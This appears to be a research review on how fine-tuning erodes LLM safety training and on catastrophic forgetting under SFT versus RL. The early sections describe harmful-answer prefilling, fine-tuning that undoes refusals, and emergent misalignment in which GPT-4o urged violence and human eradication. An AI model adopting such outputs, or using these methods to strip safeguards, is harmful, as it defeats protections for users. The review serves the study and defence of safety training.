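A model may comply because it no longer distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones, or because it still does but answers anyway. To find out which, Cao and colleagues trained a probe on each original model. A probe is a simple classifier that reads the network's internal activity, here to predict whether a request is harmful. They applied it unchanged to the fine-tuned versions and measured how well it separated the two kinds of request:

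*d*′ = (mean score of harmful requests − mean score of harmless requests) / standard deviation within the groups

At the last token of the request, every fine-tuned model kept 97 to 113 percent of the original separation between harmful and harmless requests, including one that complied with 91.7 percent of harmful requests. The separation shrank slightly later, at the last formatting token before the answer, where models with weakened refusals kept a median of 38 percent and the others kept 87 percent. Harmful requests had moved towards the harmless side, and those the model went on to answer had moved furthest.

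The probes' near-perfect accuracy is partly due to differences between the datasets that the two kinds of request came from. On requests from other datasets, models with weakened refusals kept a median of 84 percent of the separation between the two kinds at the end of the request and 46 percent just before the answer. Probes also show only whether information is present, not whether the model uses it.

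Cao and colleagues note that pretrained models already distinguish harmful from harmless requests. Safety training mainly adds a link from that recognition to a refusal, and fine-tuning appears to weaken this link. A model that still recognises harmful requests after fine-tuning may therefore have lost its safety training.

Guo and colleagues describe the link as "routing" and locate the damage in the network's last layers. When they copied the last layer's activity from the safe model into the fine-tuned one, it regained 96.9 percent of its preference for refusing. This is little evidence of where the damage lies, because the network computes its next-token probabilities directly from that activity, so copying it would restore the refusal even if the damage were in an earlier layer.

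They also measured how sensitive the probability of a refusal is to small changes in the weights. In one part of the last layer, this sensitivity rose 11.2-fold, compared with 1.2-fold for answers to science questions. But the loss of refusals may itself have caused the rise, because the gradient for a refusal is close to zero when a refusal is very likely and grows as it becomes unlikely.

### The first few tokens of an answer

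In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024), the lead author of the 2023 experiments and other researchers argue that refusal training acts mainly on how an answer begins. The probability of a harmful answer *h* to a request *x* is a product:

*P*(*h* | *x*) = *P*(first token | *x*) · *P*(rest of *h* | *x*, first token)

If training cuts the first factor from 0.5 to 0.001, the whole harmful answer becomes 500 times less likely, even though the second factor is unchanged. Anything that then raises the first factor makes the harmful answer more likely again.

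Researchers tested whether a refusal's opening words are enough to make the rest of the answer safe. The pretrained Llama-2-7B, which had no safety training, gave harmful answers to 68.6 percent of harmful requests. When they started its answers with "I apologize, but I cannot", the rate fell to 2.1 percent. The model had already learned from ordinary text how to continue a refusal.

Safety-trained models appear to rely on this shortcut. On harmful answers, the KL divergence between the safety-trained and pretrained versions was much higher at the first few tokens than at later ones. When the researchers supplied the first ten tokens of a harmful answer, Llama-2-7B-Chat produced harmful output 51.5 percent of the time.

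Guo and colleagues started a fine-tuned model's answers with "I'm sorry", which cut harmful answers from 85.7 to 34.9 percent. They take this as a sign that the model's safety knowledge was intact. But a similar opening also works on models that never had safety training, which weakens this argument.

The same account may also explain why harmless data can cause damage. Chat models often open ordinary answers with a set phrase such as "Sure, I'd be happy to help!", while task data usually start with the answer itself. Early updates therefore change the first tokens most, which may also disturb the openings of refusals. When Qi and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat to write database queries, the harmful rate rose from 1.5 to 13.6 percent in the first 10 steps and was only 14.9 percent after more than 600. This timing fits the explanation but does not prove it.

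One proposed remedy trains the model to refuse even after it has begun a harmful answer. Researchers mixed ordinary instructions with 256 examples in which a refusal often follows up to 100 tokens of a harmful answer. When the model was given the first ten tokens of a harmful answer, the rate of harmful responses fell from 51.5 to 2.9 percent with this training. Its win rate on a general helpfulness test fell from 51.8 to 49.5 percent. Later fine-tuning on harmless data also weakened the model's safety less, but fine-tuning on deliberately harmful data could still undo the training.

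Later work suggests that models have internal signals that could help extend safety training deeper into a response. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that signals of harm grow clearer as a harmful answer gets longer, when read at the formatting tokens that introduce the assistant's turn. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026), staged DPO suppressed unsafe tokens at positions 20 to 100 about 2.7 times as strongly as standard DPO did.

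Another remedy limits how far fine-tuning can change the first tokens. Qi and colleagues multiply each token's ordinary gradient by

2 / (1 + *r*^β)

where *r* is the token's new probability divided by its probability in the original model. When a token has become ten times likelier, a β of 2 leaves 2 percent of the gradient, and a β of 0.1 leaves 89 percent. They set β to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 for the rest.

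Strong limits on the early tokens worked well on harmless data, but so did a weak limit of 0.1 on every token. When the new task was summarising dialogues, the share of harmful answers was 23.4 percent after ordinary fine-tuning, 3.2 percent with strong early limits and 3.9 percent with the weak limit throughout. The early tokens clearly needed stronger protection only when the data were deliberately harmful. The experiment therefore gives little support to the idea that harmless data weaken safety training through the first few tokens.

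### A pull back towards pretraining

In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) propose that fine-tuned models tend to return to their pretrained behaviour because pretraining used far more data than safety training. They call this tendency elasticity.

Their argument treats a language model as a program that compresses text, since better prediction allows shorter codes. They derive how well a model compresses a large and a small dataset when a little new data joins them. The change for each dataset *D*ᵢ is inversely proportional to its size, so that

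|*D*ᵢ| · ΔKL(model ‖ *D*ᵢ) ≈ the same value for every dataset

According to a derivation by Ji and colleagues, if the pretraining data are 10,000 times larger than the safety data, further fine-tuning worsens the fit to the safety data about 10,000 times as much as the fit to the pretraining data. They compare this to two springs in series, where the weaker one stretches further. The derivation assumes that the data follow a particular statistical distribution and that one model is trained on all the datasets together, whereas real fine-tuning no longer includes the older data.

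One experiment saved copies of a model at successive points in its fine-tuning, then trained later copies on the outputs of earlier ones, and earlier copies on the outputs of later ones. Training later copies on earlier outputs gave a lower loss in every comparison, though sometimes only slightly (0.2320 against 0.2327). Another experiment trained models on 1,000 to 10,000 safe answers and then on up to 2,000 unsafe ones. Models trained on more safe answers lost their safety faster at first, then more slowly. The effect was stronger in larger models and in those with more pretraining.

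This second experiment used data that directly opposed the safety training, so it doesn't show that harmless data have the same effect. Guo and colleagues' results partly contradict its findings. They gave some models extra safety training on 256 examples and others on about 10,000, after which none of the models gave harmful answers. After fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, the models with more safety training gave fewer harmful answers in all four comparisons. For Llama fine-tuned on Alpaca, the harmful rate was 59.6 percent with about 10,000 safety examples and 85.7 percent with 256. Yet the models with 256 extra examples always did worse than those with none.

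Elasticity and the first-token explanation could both be true, since a model might drift back towards its pretrained behaviour mainly in how its answers begin. Fine-tuning might instead damage refusals at random. Researchers could distinguish drift from random damage by measuring whether a model's answers move closer to those of its pretrained version as it learns a harmless task.

*From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) lists several other possible explanations. For example, the new data may be similar to the safety data, or training on a new task may move the model's weights out of a "safe basin".

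### Emergent misalignment

Lost refusals are different from emergent misalignment, which Jan Betley and colleagues described in 2025. A model with weakened refusals helps users who ask for something harmful, while an emergently misaligned model may give harmful answers even to innocent questions. After Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code alone, it responded to questions unrelated to programming by suggesting violence as a way to make quick money and advocating the eradication of humanity, as Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) recount in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*.

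Fine-tuning can greatly weaken safety training. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), fine-tuning Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial data raised its rate of misaligned answers from 0 to 40.7 percent.

Some researchers think the two effects have the same cause. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) argues that training on insecure code erodes the internal structures behind the model's earlier safe behaviour. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that a model's internal activity on a question, measured before the narrow training, could help predict how misaligned its answer would be afterwards. That suggests the model's existing tendencies play a part, but does not show that safety training had been holding them back.

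Domingues and colleagues' benchmark helps separate the effects. For 12 of its 13 harmful datasets, they also trained models on the same prompts with good answers. These control models showed almost no misalignment, so fine-tuning on those prompts was not enough to cause it.

The benchmark also scores eight kinds of misconduct separately and tracks refusals and general ability. For four of them, including dangerous content and abuse, a refusal counts as a good answer, so lost refusals alone can raise the misconduct score. For deception, sycophancy, discrimination and hallucination, the researchers leave refusals out. A rise in deception without a loss of general ability is therefore better evidence of new misconduct than a rise in dangerous content or abuse.

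Comparing the fine-tuned model with the pretrained model would also help. If the fine-tuned model often produces unrequested harmful content and the pretrained model rarely does, lost safety training cannot be the whole explanation. Another test would be to restore refusals with a few safety examples and see whether the unrequested harmful content also stops.

### Defences and their cost to the new task

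*Fundamental Safety-Capability Trade-offs in Fine-tuning Large Language Models* (2025) divides defences into those that add safety examples to the training data and those that keep the weights close to the original model's. In Qi and colleagues' 2023 experiments, adding 250 safety examples to the Alpaca fine-tuning data cut GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmfulness rate from 31.8 to 21.8 percent. With 1,000 examples, the rate was about the same, at 22.1 percent. Qi and colleagues did not measure whether the added examples reduced performance on the new task.

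SafeLoRA, from 2024, restricts the weights after training. It uses the difference between the safety-trained and pretrained weights as a guide to which changes are safe, and projects a LoRA update onto this direction if the update departs too far from it. Vishnubhotla and colleagues compared SafeLoRA with ordinary LoRA, choosing the most accurate version of each. The table also gives results for Qi and colleagues' limits on the first tokens. The rates of harmful responses can't be compared between the two defences, because the researchers used different questions and judges.

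| Defence | Model and new task | Harmful answers without → with defence (%) | New-task score without → with defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-token limits | Llama-2-7B-Chat, dialogue summaries | 23.4 → 3.2 | 51.7 → 50.1 |
| First-token limits | Llama-2-7B-Chat, database queries | 15.4 → 3.2 | 99.1 → 98.5 |
| First-token limits | Llama-2-7B-Chat, mathematics | 3.3 → 2.0 | 41.7 → 37.4 |
| SafeLoRA | Llama-3.1-8B, mathematics | 6.9 → 3.2 | 68.5 → 67.8 |
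| SafeLoRA | Llama-3.1-8B, science | 3.6 → 6.7 | 74.1 → 69.9 |
| SafeLoRA | Qwen3-4B, mathematics | 8.5 → 6.9 | 72.8 → 79.1 |
| SafeLoRA | Qwen3-8B, science | 5.7 → 9.7 | 77.7 → 75.9 |

The loss of accuracy was often small, but on science questions SafeLoRA made two models both less accurate and less safe. Choosing the safest version can also reduce accuracy substantially. For Llama-3.1-8B on mathematics, it lowered the rate of harmful responses from 3.2 to 2.5 percent, but accuracy fell from 67.8 to 49.7 percent.

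*RefusalGuard* (2026) tries to preserve the internal patterns behind refusals during training. It protected refusals much better than ordinary LoRA when the new data were harmless mathematics problems. In a separate test with harmful fine-tuning, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 63.5 percent on mathematics with RefusalGuard, compared with 72.5 percent with ordinary LoRA.

Ordinary LoRA partly protects against this weakening, compared with training all the weights. In Guo and colleagues' experiments on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the rate of harmful answers with LoRA was 2.4 percent after training on 100 Alpaca examples and 44.8 percent after 5,000. LoRA also preserved general ability much better, scoring 65.3 on MMLU after 5,000 examples, compared with 28.0 for full fine-tuning. The researchers did not report how well each method learned the new task.

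Developers can also restore refusals after fine-tuning. Guo and colleagues needed only 10 safety examples to bring harmful answers back to zero after training on 100 harmless examples. After training on 5,000, 50 safety examples were enough. General scores mostly held steady or rose, but one Llama model lost 10.6 points on a reading test.

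## Why some training runs forget more than others

Two training runs can teach a model the same task equally well and leave it with very different amounts of its old ability. In 2025, several groups attributed this difference to the training method, reporting that RL preserves far more prior ability than SFT at equal accuracy on the new task. The usual explanation is that forgetting grows with the model's KL divergence from its starting point, and that training on the model's own outputs, as RL does, keeps this divergence small. Later work disputes parts of each of these claims. *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain* (Joshi, Srebro and Malach, 2026) traces much of SFT's forgetting to the learning rate, the step size of gradient descent.

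### RL and SFT on the same tasks

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct separately on mathematics problems, chemistry questions and software tool use, and trained a robot-control model to pick up a can. They used the same prompts for SFT and RL. For RL they used GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), in which the model writes several answers to each prompt, and training makes an answer more likely if it scores above the group's average and less likely if it scores below. A right answer scored 1 and a wrong one 0, with no penalty for drifting from the starting model.

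Because results depend on settings such as the learning rate, the researchers trained dozens of models and compared the best trade-offs each method reached. They measured prior capabilities on six benchmarks, including MMLU and IFEval, a test of following precise instructions. As the RL models improved on the new task, their benchmark scores stayed almost the same, while the SFT models' scores fell. In mathematics, even small gains from SFT came with a sharp loss of prior capabilities. In chemistry and tool use, SFT models kept some of their old ability at moderate accuracy on the new task, but lost it quickly as that accuracy rose.

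In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern in four Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. The new tasks were IFEval, MMLU and Countdown, a puzzle in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target. For SFT, they used correct answers written by the larger Llama-3.3-70B. The table gives the change on the new task, then the average change across the other tasks, both in percentage points.

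| Model | New task | SFT: new task / other tasks | GRPO: new task / other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | IFEval | +25.2 / −27.8 | +18.4 / −3.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | MMLU | +11.1 / −38.5 | +14.6 / +0.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Countdown | +25.5 / −36.4 | +60.4 / +0.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | IFEval | +24.2 / −5.6 | +17.0 / −0.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | MMLU | +9.4 / −14.6 | +8.4 / −0.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Countdown | +10.4 / −29.2 | +29.2 / +0.3 |

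On IFEval, SFT also learned more than RL, so those two rows do not compare the methods at equal accuracy. On Countdown, RL learned much more than SFT and forgot much less.

### Distance from the starting model

Shenfeld and colleagues used a small network to find out what forgetting depends on, because they needed many runs trained to completion, which would have taken too much compute with language models. They first trained the network to classify handwritten digits as even or odd and to recognise pictures of clothing, then fine-tuned it on the digits alone and measured how much it forgot about clothing. The network answered with a digit, and any even digit counted as correct for an even image, so it could solve the task in many ways. SFT trained it on one arbitrary choice of correct digits, while RL rewarded any correct digit.

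Forgetting closely followed the average of

KL(π₀(· | *x*) ‖ π(· | *x*))

where π₀ is the starting model, π is the fine-tuned one and *x* is an input from the new task. Developers can therefore calculate this distance without any data from the old tasks. A quadratic curve based on it accounted for 96 percent of the variation in forgetting (an R² of 0.96), and SFT and RL runs fell on the same curve. In the language models the R² was 0.71.

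Other measures did worse in the small network. Changes in the weights gave an R² of 0.34 to 0.58, and changes in the network's internal activity gave 0.52 to 0.55. But KL in the opposite direction reached 0.93, so the experiment is weak evidence about which direction matters. The researchers also tested the idea that RL forgets less because it changes fewer weights. Their RL updates left many weights unchanged only because a 16-bit number format rounded small changes away. With 32-bit numbers, the pattern disappeared and performance stayed the same.

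A correlation does not show that distance causes forgetting, so they also changed the distance directly. Let *p* be the starting model's distribution over answers, *p*(correct) the total probability it gives to correct answers, and *q* any distribution that gives only correct ones. Then

KL(*q* ‖ *p*) = KL(*q* ‖ *p* restricted to correct answers) − log *p*(correct)

The last term is fixed, so the closest *q* is the starting model with its wrong answers removed and the remaining probabilities rescaled to sum to 1. Suppose a model gives answers A, B and C with probabilities 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, and that A and B are correct. The closest model that is always correct gives A with probability 0.75 and B with 0.25, at a distance of log(1/0.8), or 0.22. A model that always gives B is also always correct, but its distance is log(1/0.2), or 1.61. Training on demonstrations that always show B moves the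 model towards this more distant solution.

In the digit task, the researchers could work out the closest perfect labelling exactly. SFT on these "oracle" labels forgot the least of all the runs, including RL, even though it was off-policy. SFT on the outputs of a network already trained with RL matched RL's trade-off. So in this task, SFT's heavy forgetting came from its labels.

### On-policy data or negative examples

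RL differs from SFT in at least two ways. In RL, the model trains on its own answers, and it learns from wrong answers as well as right ones. To separate the effects of these two differences, Shenfeld and colleagues trained models on the chemistry questions with four methods.

| | Right and wrong answers | Right answers only |
|---|---|---|
| Model's own current answers | GRPO | 1–0 Reinforce |
| Answers from elsewhere | SimPO | SFT |

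1–0 Reinforce is in effect SFT on the current model's own correct answers. SimPO, a form of preference training, trained the model to prefer the SFT answers to wrong answers from another model. 1–0 Reinforce and the other on-policy method retained more prior capabilities than SFT and moved less far in KL for the same accuracy, while SimPO behaved like SFT. This is evidence against the rival proposal that RL forgets less because it uses negative examples.

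Chen and colleagues ruled out two other ingredients of GRPO as the main reason it forgets little. GRPO without a KL penalty forgot about as little as GRPO with one, except in Llama models trained on IFEval. REINFORCE, an older algorithm that does not compare an answer with the rest of its group, also forgot little, but it often learned much less. On Countdown, Llama-3.1-8B gained 7.5 points with REINFORCE and 60.4 with GRPO, so REINFORCE may forget little partly because it changes the model less.

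*RL's Razor* gives a theoretical explanation of why on-policy training should stay close to the starting model. At each step, the model samples answers that are already likely under its current distribution, and the reward selects the correct ones. The result is the nearest distribution that gives only correct answers, as in the example above. The network may not be able to represent that distribution exactly, so the update moves to the closest one it can represent. Repeating these two steps leads to the perfectly accurate solution nearest the starting model. SFT instead moves towards whatever distribution produced the demonstrations, however far that is from the starting model.

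The proof assumes a reward of 0 or 1 and a convex set of possible models, meaning that any mixture of two models in the set is also in the set. Neural networks do not generally satisfy the convexity assumption. The proof also minimises KL(new ‖ old), whereas the best predictor of forgetting was KL(old ‖ new). The proof therefore makes the result plausible for language models but does not establish it.

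### Old peaks and new peaks

Chen and colleagues started from a puzzle about the two directions of KL divergence. RL with a KL penalty minimises the reverse direction, which lets the model concentrate on one peak, or mode, of its target distribution and ignore the others. SFT minimises the forward direction, which favours covering all the modes. On this view, "mode-seeking" RL should lose more old behaviour than SFT.

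The researchers simulated the problem with bell curves. The target had an old peak at −3, with 75 percent of the area, and a new peak at 3.5, with the remaining 25 percent. They measured how much of each target peak the model's curve covered, on a scale from 0 to 1, and stopped training once coverage of the new peak had risen by 0.9.

In the first simulation, the model had a single peak that started near the old one. The SFT objective caused slightly less forgetting than the RL objective, reducing coverage of the old peak by 0.64 compared with 0.70. A single peak has to leave the old position to reach the new one, but SFT also stretches the peak, so it still covers a little more of the old one.

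In the second simulation, the model had two peaks, one near the old target and a spare one at 0.5. The RL objective moved the spare peak to the new target and left the old one largely intact. SFT lost 0.12 of the old coverage with a learning rate of 0.15. With a rate of 0.01, it kept the old peak but failed to learn the new one. All of SFT's examples came from the new peak, and raising the probability there lowers it elsewhere. RL's examples came from the model itself, and those from the old peak already fitted the target, so training on them changed that peak little.

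Chen and colleagues argue that the second simulation is closer to a language model, which can already produce many kinds of text. That is reasonable, but RL began to forget too when they put the spare peak 4 to 6 units from its target instead of 3. RL should therefore protect old abilities best when the new task is close to something the model can already do. The spare peak also mattered more than the direction of KL, since it cut SFT's loss from 0.64 to 0.12.

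Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training*, turned the two-peak model into theorems. Let α be the share of probability that old behaviour should have and β the share the model gives it. If old and new behaviour do not overlap, SFT on new data alone minimises

KL(new data ‖ model) = log[1/(1 − β)] + error within the new behaviour

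The first term is 1.39 when β is 0.75 and falls to 0 when β is 0. The loss is therefore lowest when the model has dropped its old behaviour altogether, even if it already represents both kinds perfectly. For RL the corresponding term is

β · log(β/α) + (1 − β) · log[(1 − β)/(1 − α)]

which reaches its minimum, zero, at β = α. The old share survives.

The contrast comes mainly from the targets, not the direction of KL. The RL target contains the old behaviour by assumption, while the SFT data do not. If a share α of the SFT data came from the old behaviour, SFT would also settle at β = α, which is why replay works in this model. In ordinary RL on a new task, the target is not guaranteed to contain the old behaviour, because the KL penalty may be weak or absent. The theorems therefore do not explain why Chen and colleagues saw so little forgetting without a penalty.

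### Fresh answers and stale ones

Fully on-policy training is slow because the model has to generate new answers at every step. Chen and colleagues tested two faster versions. In Self-SFT, the initial model generates five answers to each prompt, and SFT uses the correct ones throughout training. In Iterative-SFT, the current model generates a new set at the start of each epoch (one pass through the prompts).

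Self-SFT caused heavy forgetting. Llama-3.2-1B lost an average of 34.6 points on the other tasks after Self-SFT on MMLU, compared with 28.9 after SFT on the larger model's answers and 0.3 after GRPO. Iterative-SFT caused little or no forgetting in two Qwen models trained on IFEval and MMLU, and it matched or exceeded SFT's accuracy on the new task. SFT on answers collected during an RL run caused only slightly more forgetting than RL itself.

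*Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (Padmanabhan, Gul and Goyal, 2026) reports a similar failure in models trained on news-style documents. Training on the original documents lowered Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's IFEval score from 80.7 to 65.8, and training on the initial model's paraphrases instead lowered it to 63.9.

Self-SFT's failure seems to conflict with the distance account, since the initial model's correct answers are samples from the distribution that *RL's Razor* identifies as the closest perfect solution. Self-SFT probably fails because a handful of samples represents that distribution poorly. Suppose a model can write 1,000 equally likely correct answers and the training data contain five of them. The SFT loss is lowest when each of the five has probability 0.2 and the others have none. That solution is at a distance of log(0.2/0.001),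 or 5.3, from the starting model, even though the model wrote all five answers itself. Using new answers in each epoch should make the model less likely to settle on a few, because the training examples keep changing. Chen and colleagues did not test this explanation.

### Self-distillation from demonstrations

RL requires a reward, but developers often have only demonstrations. *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026) proposed self-distillation fine-tuning (SDFT) as a way to learn on-policy from demonstrations. The same model acts as both student and teacher. The student receives only the prompt *x*, while the teacher also receives a demonstration *c* and an instruction to write its own response.

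The student writes an answer *y*. At each position, the student and the teacher both calculate probabilities for the next token, given what the student has written so far, and training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. The paper derives the method from the reverse direction, KL(student ‖ teacher), but the experiments used the forward direction because it worked better:

*L*(θ) = E[ Σ KL(π_T(· | *x*, *c*, *y*₍<t₎) ‖ π_θ(· | *x*, *y*₍<t₎)) ]

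θ is the student's weights, π_θ is the student and π_T is the teacher. The sum runs over positions *t*, *y*₍<t₎ is the answer before position *t*, and E averages over answers that the student writes. The data are therefore on-policy, but the KL has the same direction as in SFT, so good retention does not seem to require a mode-seeking loss at each token.

The teacher's weights are a moving average of the student's:

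teacher(new) = (1 − α) · teacher(old) + α · student

with α (unrelated to the α above) between 0.01 and 0.05. A frozen teacher gave worse results because it did not improve along with the student, and using the current student as its own teacher made training unstable.

The method works only if seeing a demonstration makes the model much better at the task. On the tool-use questions, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct solved 42 percent alone and 100 percent with demonstrations. The teacher was also closer to the starting model than an SFT model was (KL divergence of 0.68 versus 1.26). In the table, "older tasks" is the average score on the six benchmarks from *RL's Razor*, where the starting model scored 65.5.

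| New task | SFT: new task / older tasks | SDFT: new task / older tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Chemistry questions | 66.2 / 53.4 | 70.2 / 64.5 |
| Tool use | 63.2 / 56.0 | 70.6 / 65.4 |
| Medical questions | 35.5 / 60.2 | 40.2 / 65.4 |

SDFT also helped when the demonstrations contained answers without reasoning. When Olmo-3-7B-Think was trained on such medical answers, SFT lowered its accuracy from 31.2 to 23.5 percent, while SDFT raised it to 43.7 percent. SFT had shortened the model's reasoning to match the demonstrations.

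Small models benefit less from SDFT because they learn less from a demonstration in the prompt. On the chemistry questions, SDFT scored below SFT at 3 billion parameters, but 4 points above it at 7 billion and 7 points above it at 14 billion. SDFT took about four times as long as SFT. Students also sometimes picked up phrases such as "Based on the text..." from a teacher whose prompt included a text. SDFT worked poorly for teaching step-by-step reasoning to a model that did not already do it.

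### The learning rate

In the SDFT experiments, Shenfeld and colleagues picked each method's settings by its score on the new task alone. Joshi and colleagues showed how much this choice can matter by training Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the same tool-use data with two SFT settings. With a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵ and batches of 64 examples, the model scored 67.35 percent on the new task, and its average on older tasks fell from 64.97 to 54.26. With a rate of 10⁻⁵ and batches of 16, it scored 1.03 points lower on the new task but 9.27 points higher on the older ones.

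The tool-use test has only 97 questions, so 1.03 points is one question. Anyone choosing by the score on the new task alone would have picked the first version and concluded that SFT causes catastrophic forgetting. The smaller batches give the model more updates in the same two epochs, which partly makes up for the smaller steps.

Joshi and colleagues then repeated four of Chen and colleagues' comparisons with Llama models. The table again gives changes in points on the new task and on the other tasks.

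| Model and new task | SFT, original settings | SFT, lower rate and smaller batches | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, MMLU | +9.3 / −33.0 | +12.1 / +0.6 | +12.0 / −1.2 |
| 8B, IFEval | +22.6 / −25.9 | +18.2 / −1.6 | +21.4 / −2.0 |
| 1B, MMLU | +4.3 / −24.0 | +6.2 / −2.7 | +8.7 / −0.1 |
| 1B, IFEval | +26.3 / −20.8 | +24.6 / −3.9 | +21.6 / −0.3 |

Most of SFT's forgetting disappeared. RL still forgot less than SFT on both tasks in the smaller model. Joshi and colleagues left out Countdown, on which RL had its largest lead, because the available SFT answers did not include reasoning.

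Chen and colleagues had also tried a lower learning rate. In their Self-SFT runs it reduced forgetting, but the model never reached the same accuracy on the new task, even after ten epochs. They used batches of 64 or 128, which may explain part of the difference. It is also unclear which learning rate produced their published SFT results. Their paper lists 5 × 10⁻⁶ for the larger models, while Joshi and colleagues took 5 × 10⁻⁵ from the released training script. The higher rate is more probable, since it reproduced the loss on other tasks fairly closely (33.0 points compared with 38.5).

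To compare SFT and SDFT more fairly, Joshi and colleagues tried seven learning rates and three batch sizes for each method. They also tried two values of α for SDFT, so it had twice as many settings to choose from. They then chose the settings with the highest sum of the change on the new task and the average change across nine kinds of prior capability. They added questions from the American bar exam to the chemistry and tool-use tasks. The last two columns give the largest gain each method achieved when the loss on older tasks was limited to 2 or 3 points.

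| New task | Method | Gain | Loss on older tasks | Gain, loss limit 2 | Gain, loss limit 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | SFT | 34.6 | 1.4 | 34.6 | 35.6 |
| Chemistry | SDFT | 37.0 | 3.2 | 31.2 | 36.0 |
| Tool use | SFT | 28.5 | 2.8 | 25.1 | 28.5 |
| Tool use | SDFT | 28.5 | 2.1 | 27.1 | 28.5 |
| Bar exam | SFT | 23.3 | 9.9 | 7.3 | 7.3 |
| Bar exam | SDFT | 26.7 | 5.4 | 8.6 | 18.5 |

SFT and SDFT were about equal on chemistry and tool use, but SDFT was clearly better on the bar exam, where it learned more and forgot about half as much. With a permitted loss of 3 points, it gained more than twice as much as SFT. The difference in forgetting was largest in mathematics, where SFT lost about 19 points and SDFT about 2. Both lost about 23 points on IFEval, so on-policy training did not protect every ability.

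SDFT also allowed a wider range of learning rates before forgetting went from mild to catastrophic. This helps developers who cannot test many settings, though their models could still forget heavily if they chose settings only by performance on the new task. Gentler training can also limit gains on the new task. Three epochs at a low learning rate did not quite match the best chemistry gains from two epochs at a higher one.

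These results show that a model does not need on-policy data to learn a task with little forgetting. The oracle experiment in *RL's Razor* had already suggested this, since off-policy SFT on the right labels forgot less than RL. But Joshi and colleagues did not rerun the main comparison in *RL's Razor*, which covered dozens of settings and favoured RL. That comparison may have missed the settings where SFT forgets least, but nobody has shown that it did.

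The results do not contradict the claim about distance either. Joshi and colleagues did not measure KL, and a low learning rate may reduce forgetting by keeping the model close to its starting point. They did track the size of the weight changes and the loss on the new task, but neither distinguished the runs that forgot catastrophically from the others.

High learning rates mostly damaged generated answers. At the highest rate, scores fell by 20 to 49 points on tests that require a written answer, but by only 3 to 8 points on tests with fixed options. Some of the knowledge may therefore remain in the model but go unused when it writes answers.

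### How well KL predicts forgetting elsewhere

KL predicts forgetting much less well in Chen and colleagues' experiments than in *RL's Razor*. Across models, methods and tasks, its correlation with forgetting was 0.52, or an R² of 0.27 for a linear fit. Pooling the tasks may have weakened the relationship, because KL was far larger on Countdown than elsewhere. But comparisons within a task were also mixed. GRPO, the RL method, had both the smallest KL and the least forgetting in all six combinations of model and task. Between the two kinds of SFT, Self-SFT and standard SFT, the one with the larger KL forgot less in four of the six.

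Padmanabhan and colleagues tested whether KL correlates with forgetting in models that learned new facts from documents. On the news-style texts, the correlations for IFEval and mathematics ranged from 0.22 to 0.54. On biomedical texts, three of the four correlations were negative, at −0.40 to −0.55, and the fourth was 0.39. Each correlation comes from only six runs, so it would have to exceed about 0.8 in magnitude to be clearly distinguishable from chance. The results therefore neither confirm nor rule out the relationship. Adding a KL penalty to ordinary fine-tuning also gave inconsistent results. On the news-style texts, it almost eliminated the losses in the smallest Qwen model but left Llama's IFEval score slightly lower than without the penalty.

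The benchmarks that had improved most between the pretrained and chat versions of a model also tended to fall most when the chat version was fine-tuned on the news-style texts. The correlation was 0.83 to 0.98 in three models and 0.56 in the fourth, Qwen3-8B. On one reasoning benchmark, Qwen3-8B's pretrained version scored 56.5 and its chat version 47.4, and fine-tuning raised the chat version's score to 53.9. This fits Ji and colleagues' proposal that fine-tuning pulls models back towards their pretrained behaviour. The correlations are probably somewhat too high, because the gain and the later loss are both calculated from the same chat-model score, so any error in that score shifts both in the same direction.

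Rojas Nunez, Sawant and colleagues (2026) report an apparent counterexample to the KL account in *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting*. After training on science questions, their RL model was further from the starting model in KL than their SFT model, yet it had forgotten less. They suggest that forgetting depends on how much of the network's internal machinery survives. To measure this, they searched for the attention heads that each model relied on to answer chemistry questions. The RL model still used about 68 percent of the heads that the starting model had relied on, and the SFT model used 52 percent.

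However, the study measured KL on the older benchmarks, while *RL's Razor* measured it on the new task, so the two do not test the same relationship. The study's RL run also began from the SFT model rather than the original, so RL may have repaired damage rather than avoided it. Finally, the researchers identified the heads using questions about chemistry, the new task, which provides little evidence about the mechanisms behind the abilities the model lost during SFT.

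### Forgetting during RL

During RL, a model can also lose abilities that it learned earlier in the same run. Shen, Milani and colleagues (2026), in *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training*, explain how this can happen even when the set of prompts never changes. GRPO compares each answer with the average of its group. If all the answers are right, or all are wrong, none differs from the average and the prompt has no effect on training. A problem that the model has mastered therefore stops affecting training, and updates for other problems can make the model worse at solving it. Once the model starts to make mistakes on the problem, it affects training again and the model can relearn it. But if the model stops producing any right answers, it gets no reward to learn from and may not recover.

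Like Harmon and colleagues, the researchers count gains and losses separately, but they measure both against the model's best accuracy so far on each problem:

net gain = attained gain − unrecovered loss

The attained gain is the rise from the starting accuracy to the best accuracy so far. The unrecovered loss is the fall from that best to the current accuracy. If a model's success rate on a problem goes from 20 to 80 percent and then to 50, it has an attained gain of 60 points, an unrecovered loss of 30 and a net gain of 30.

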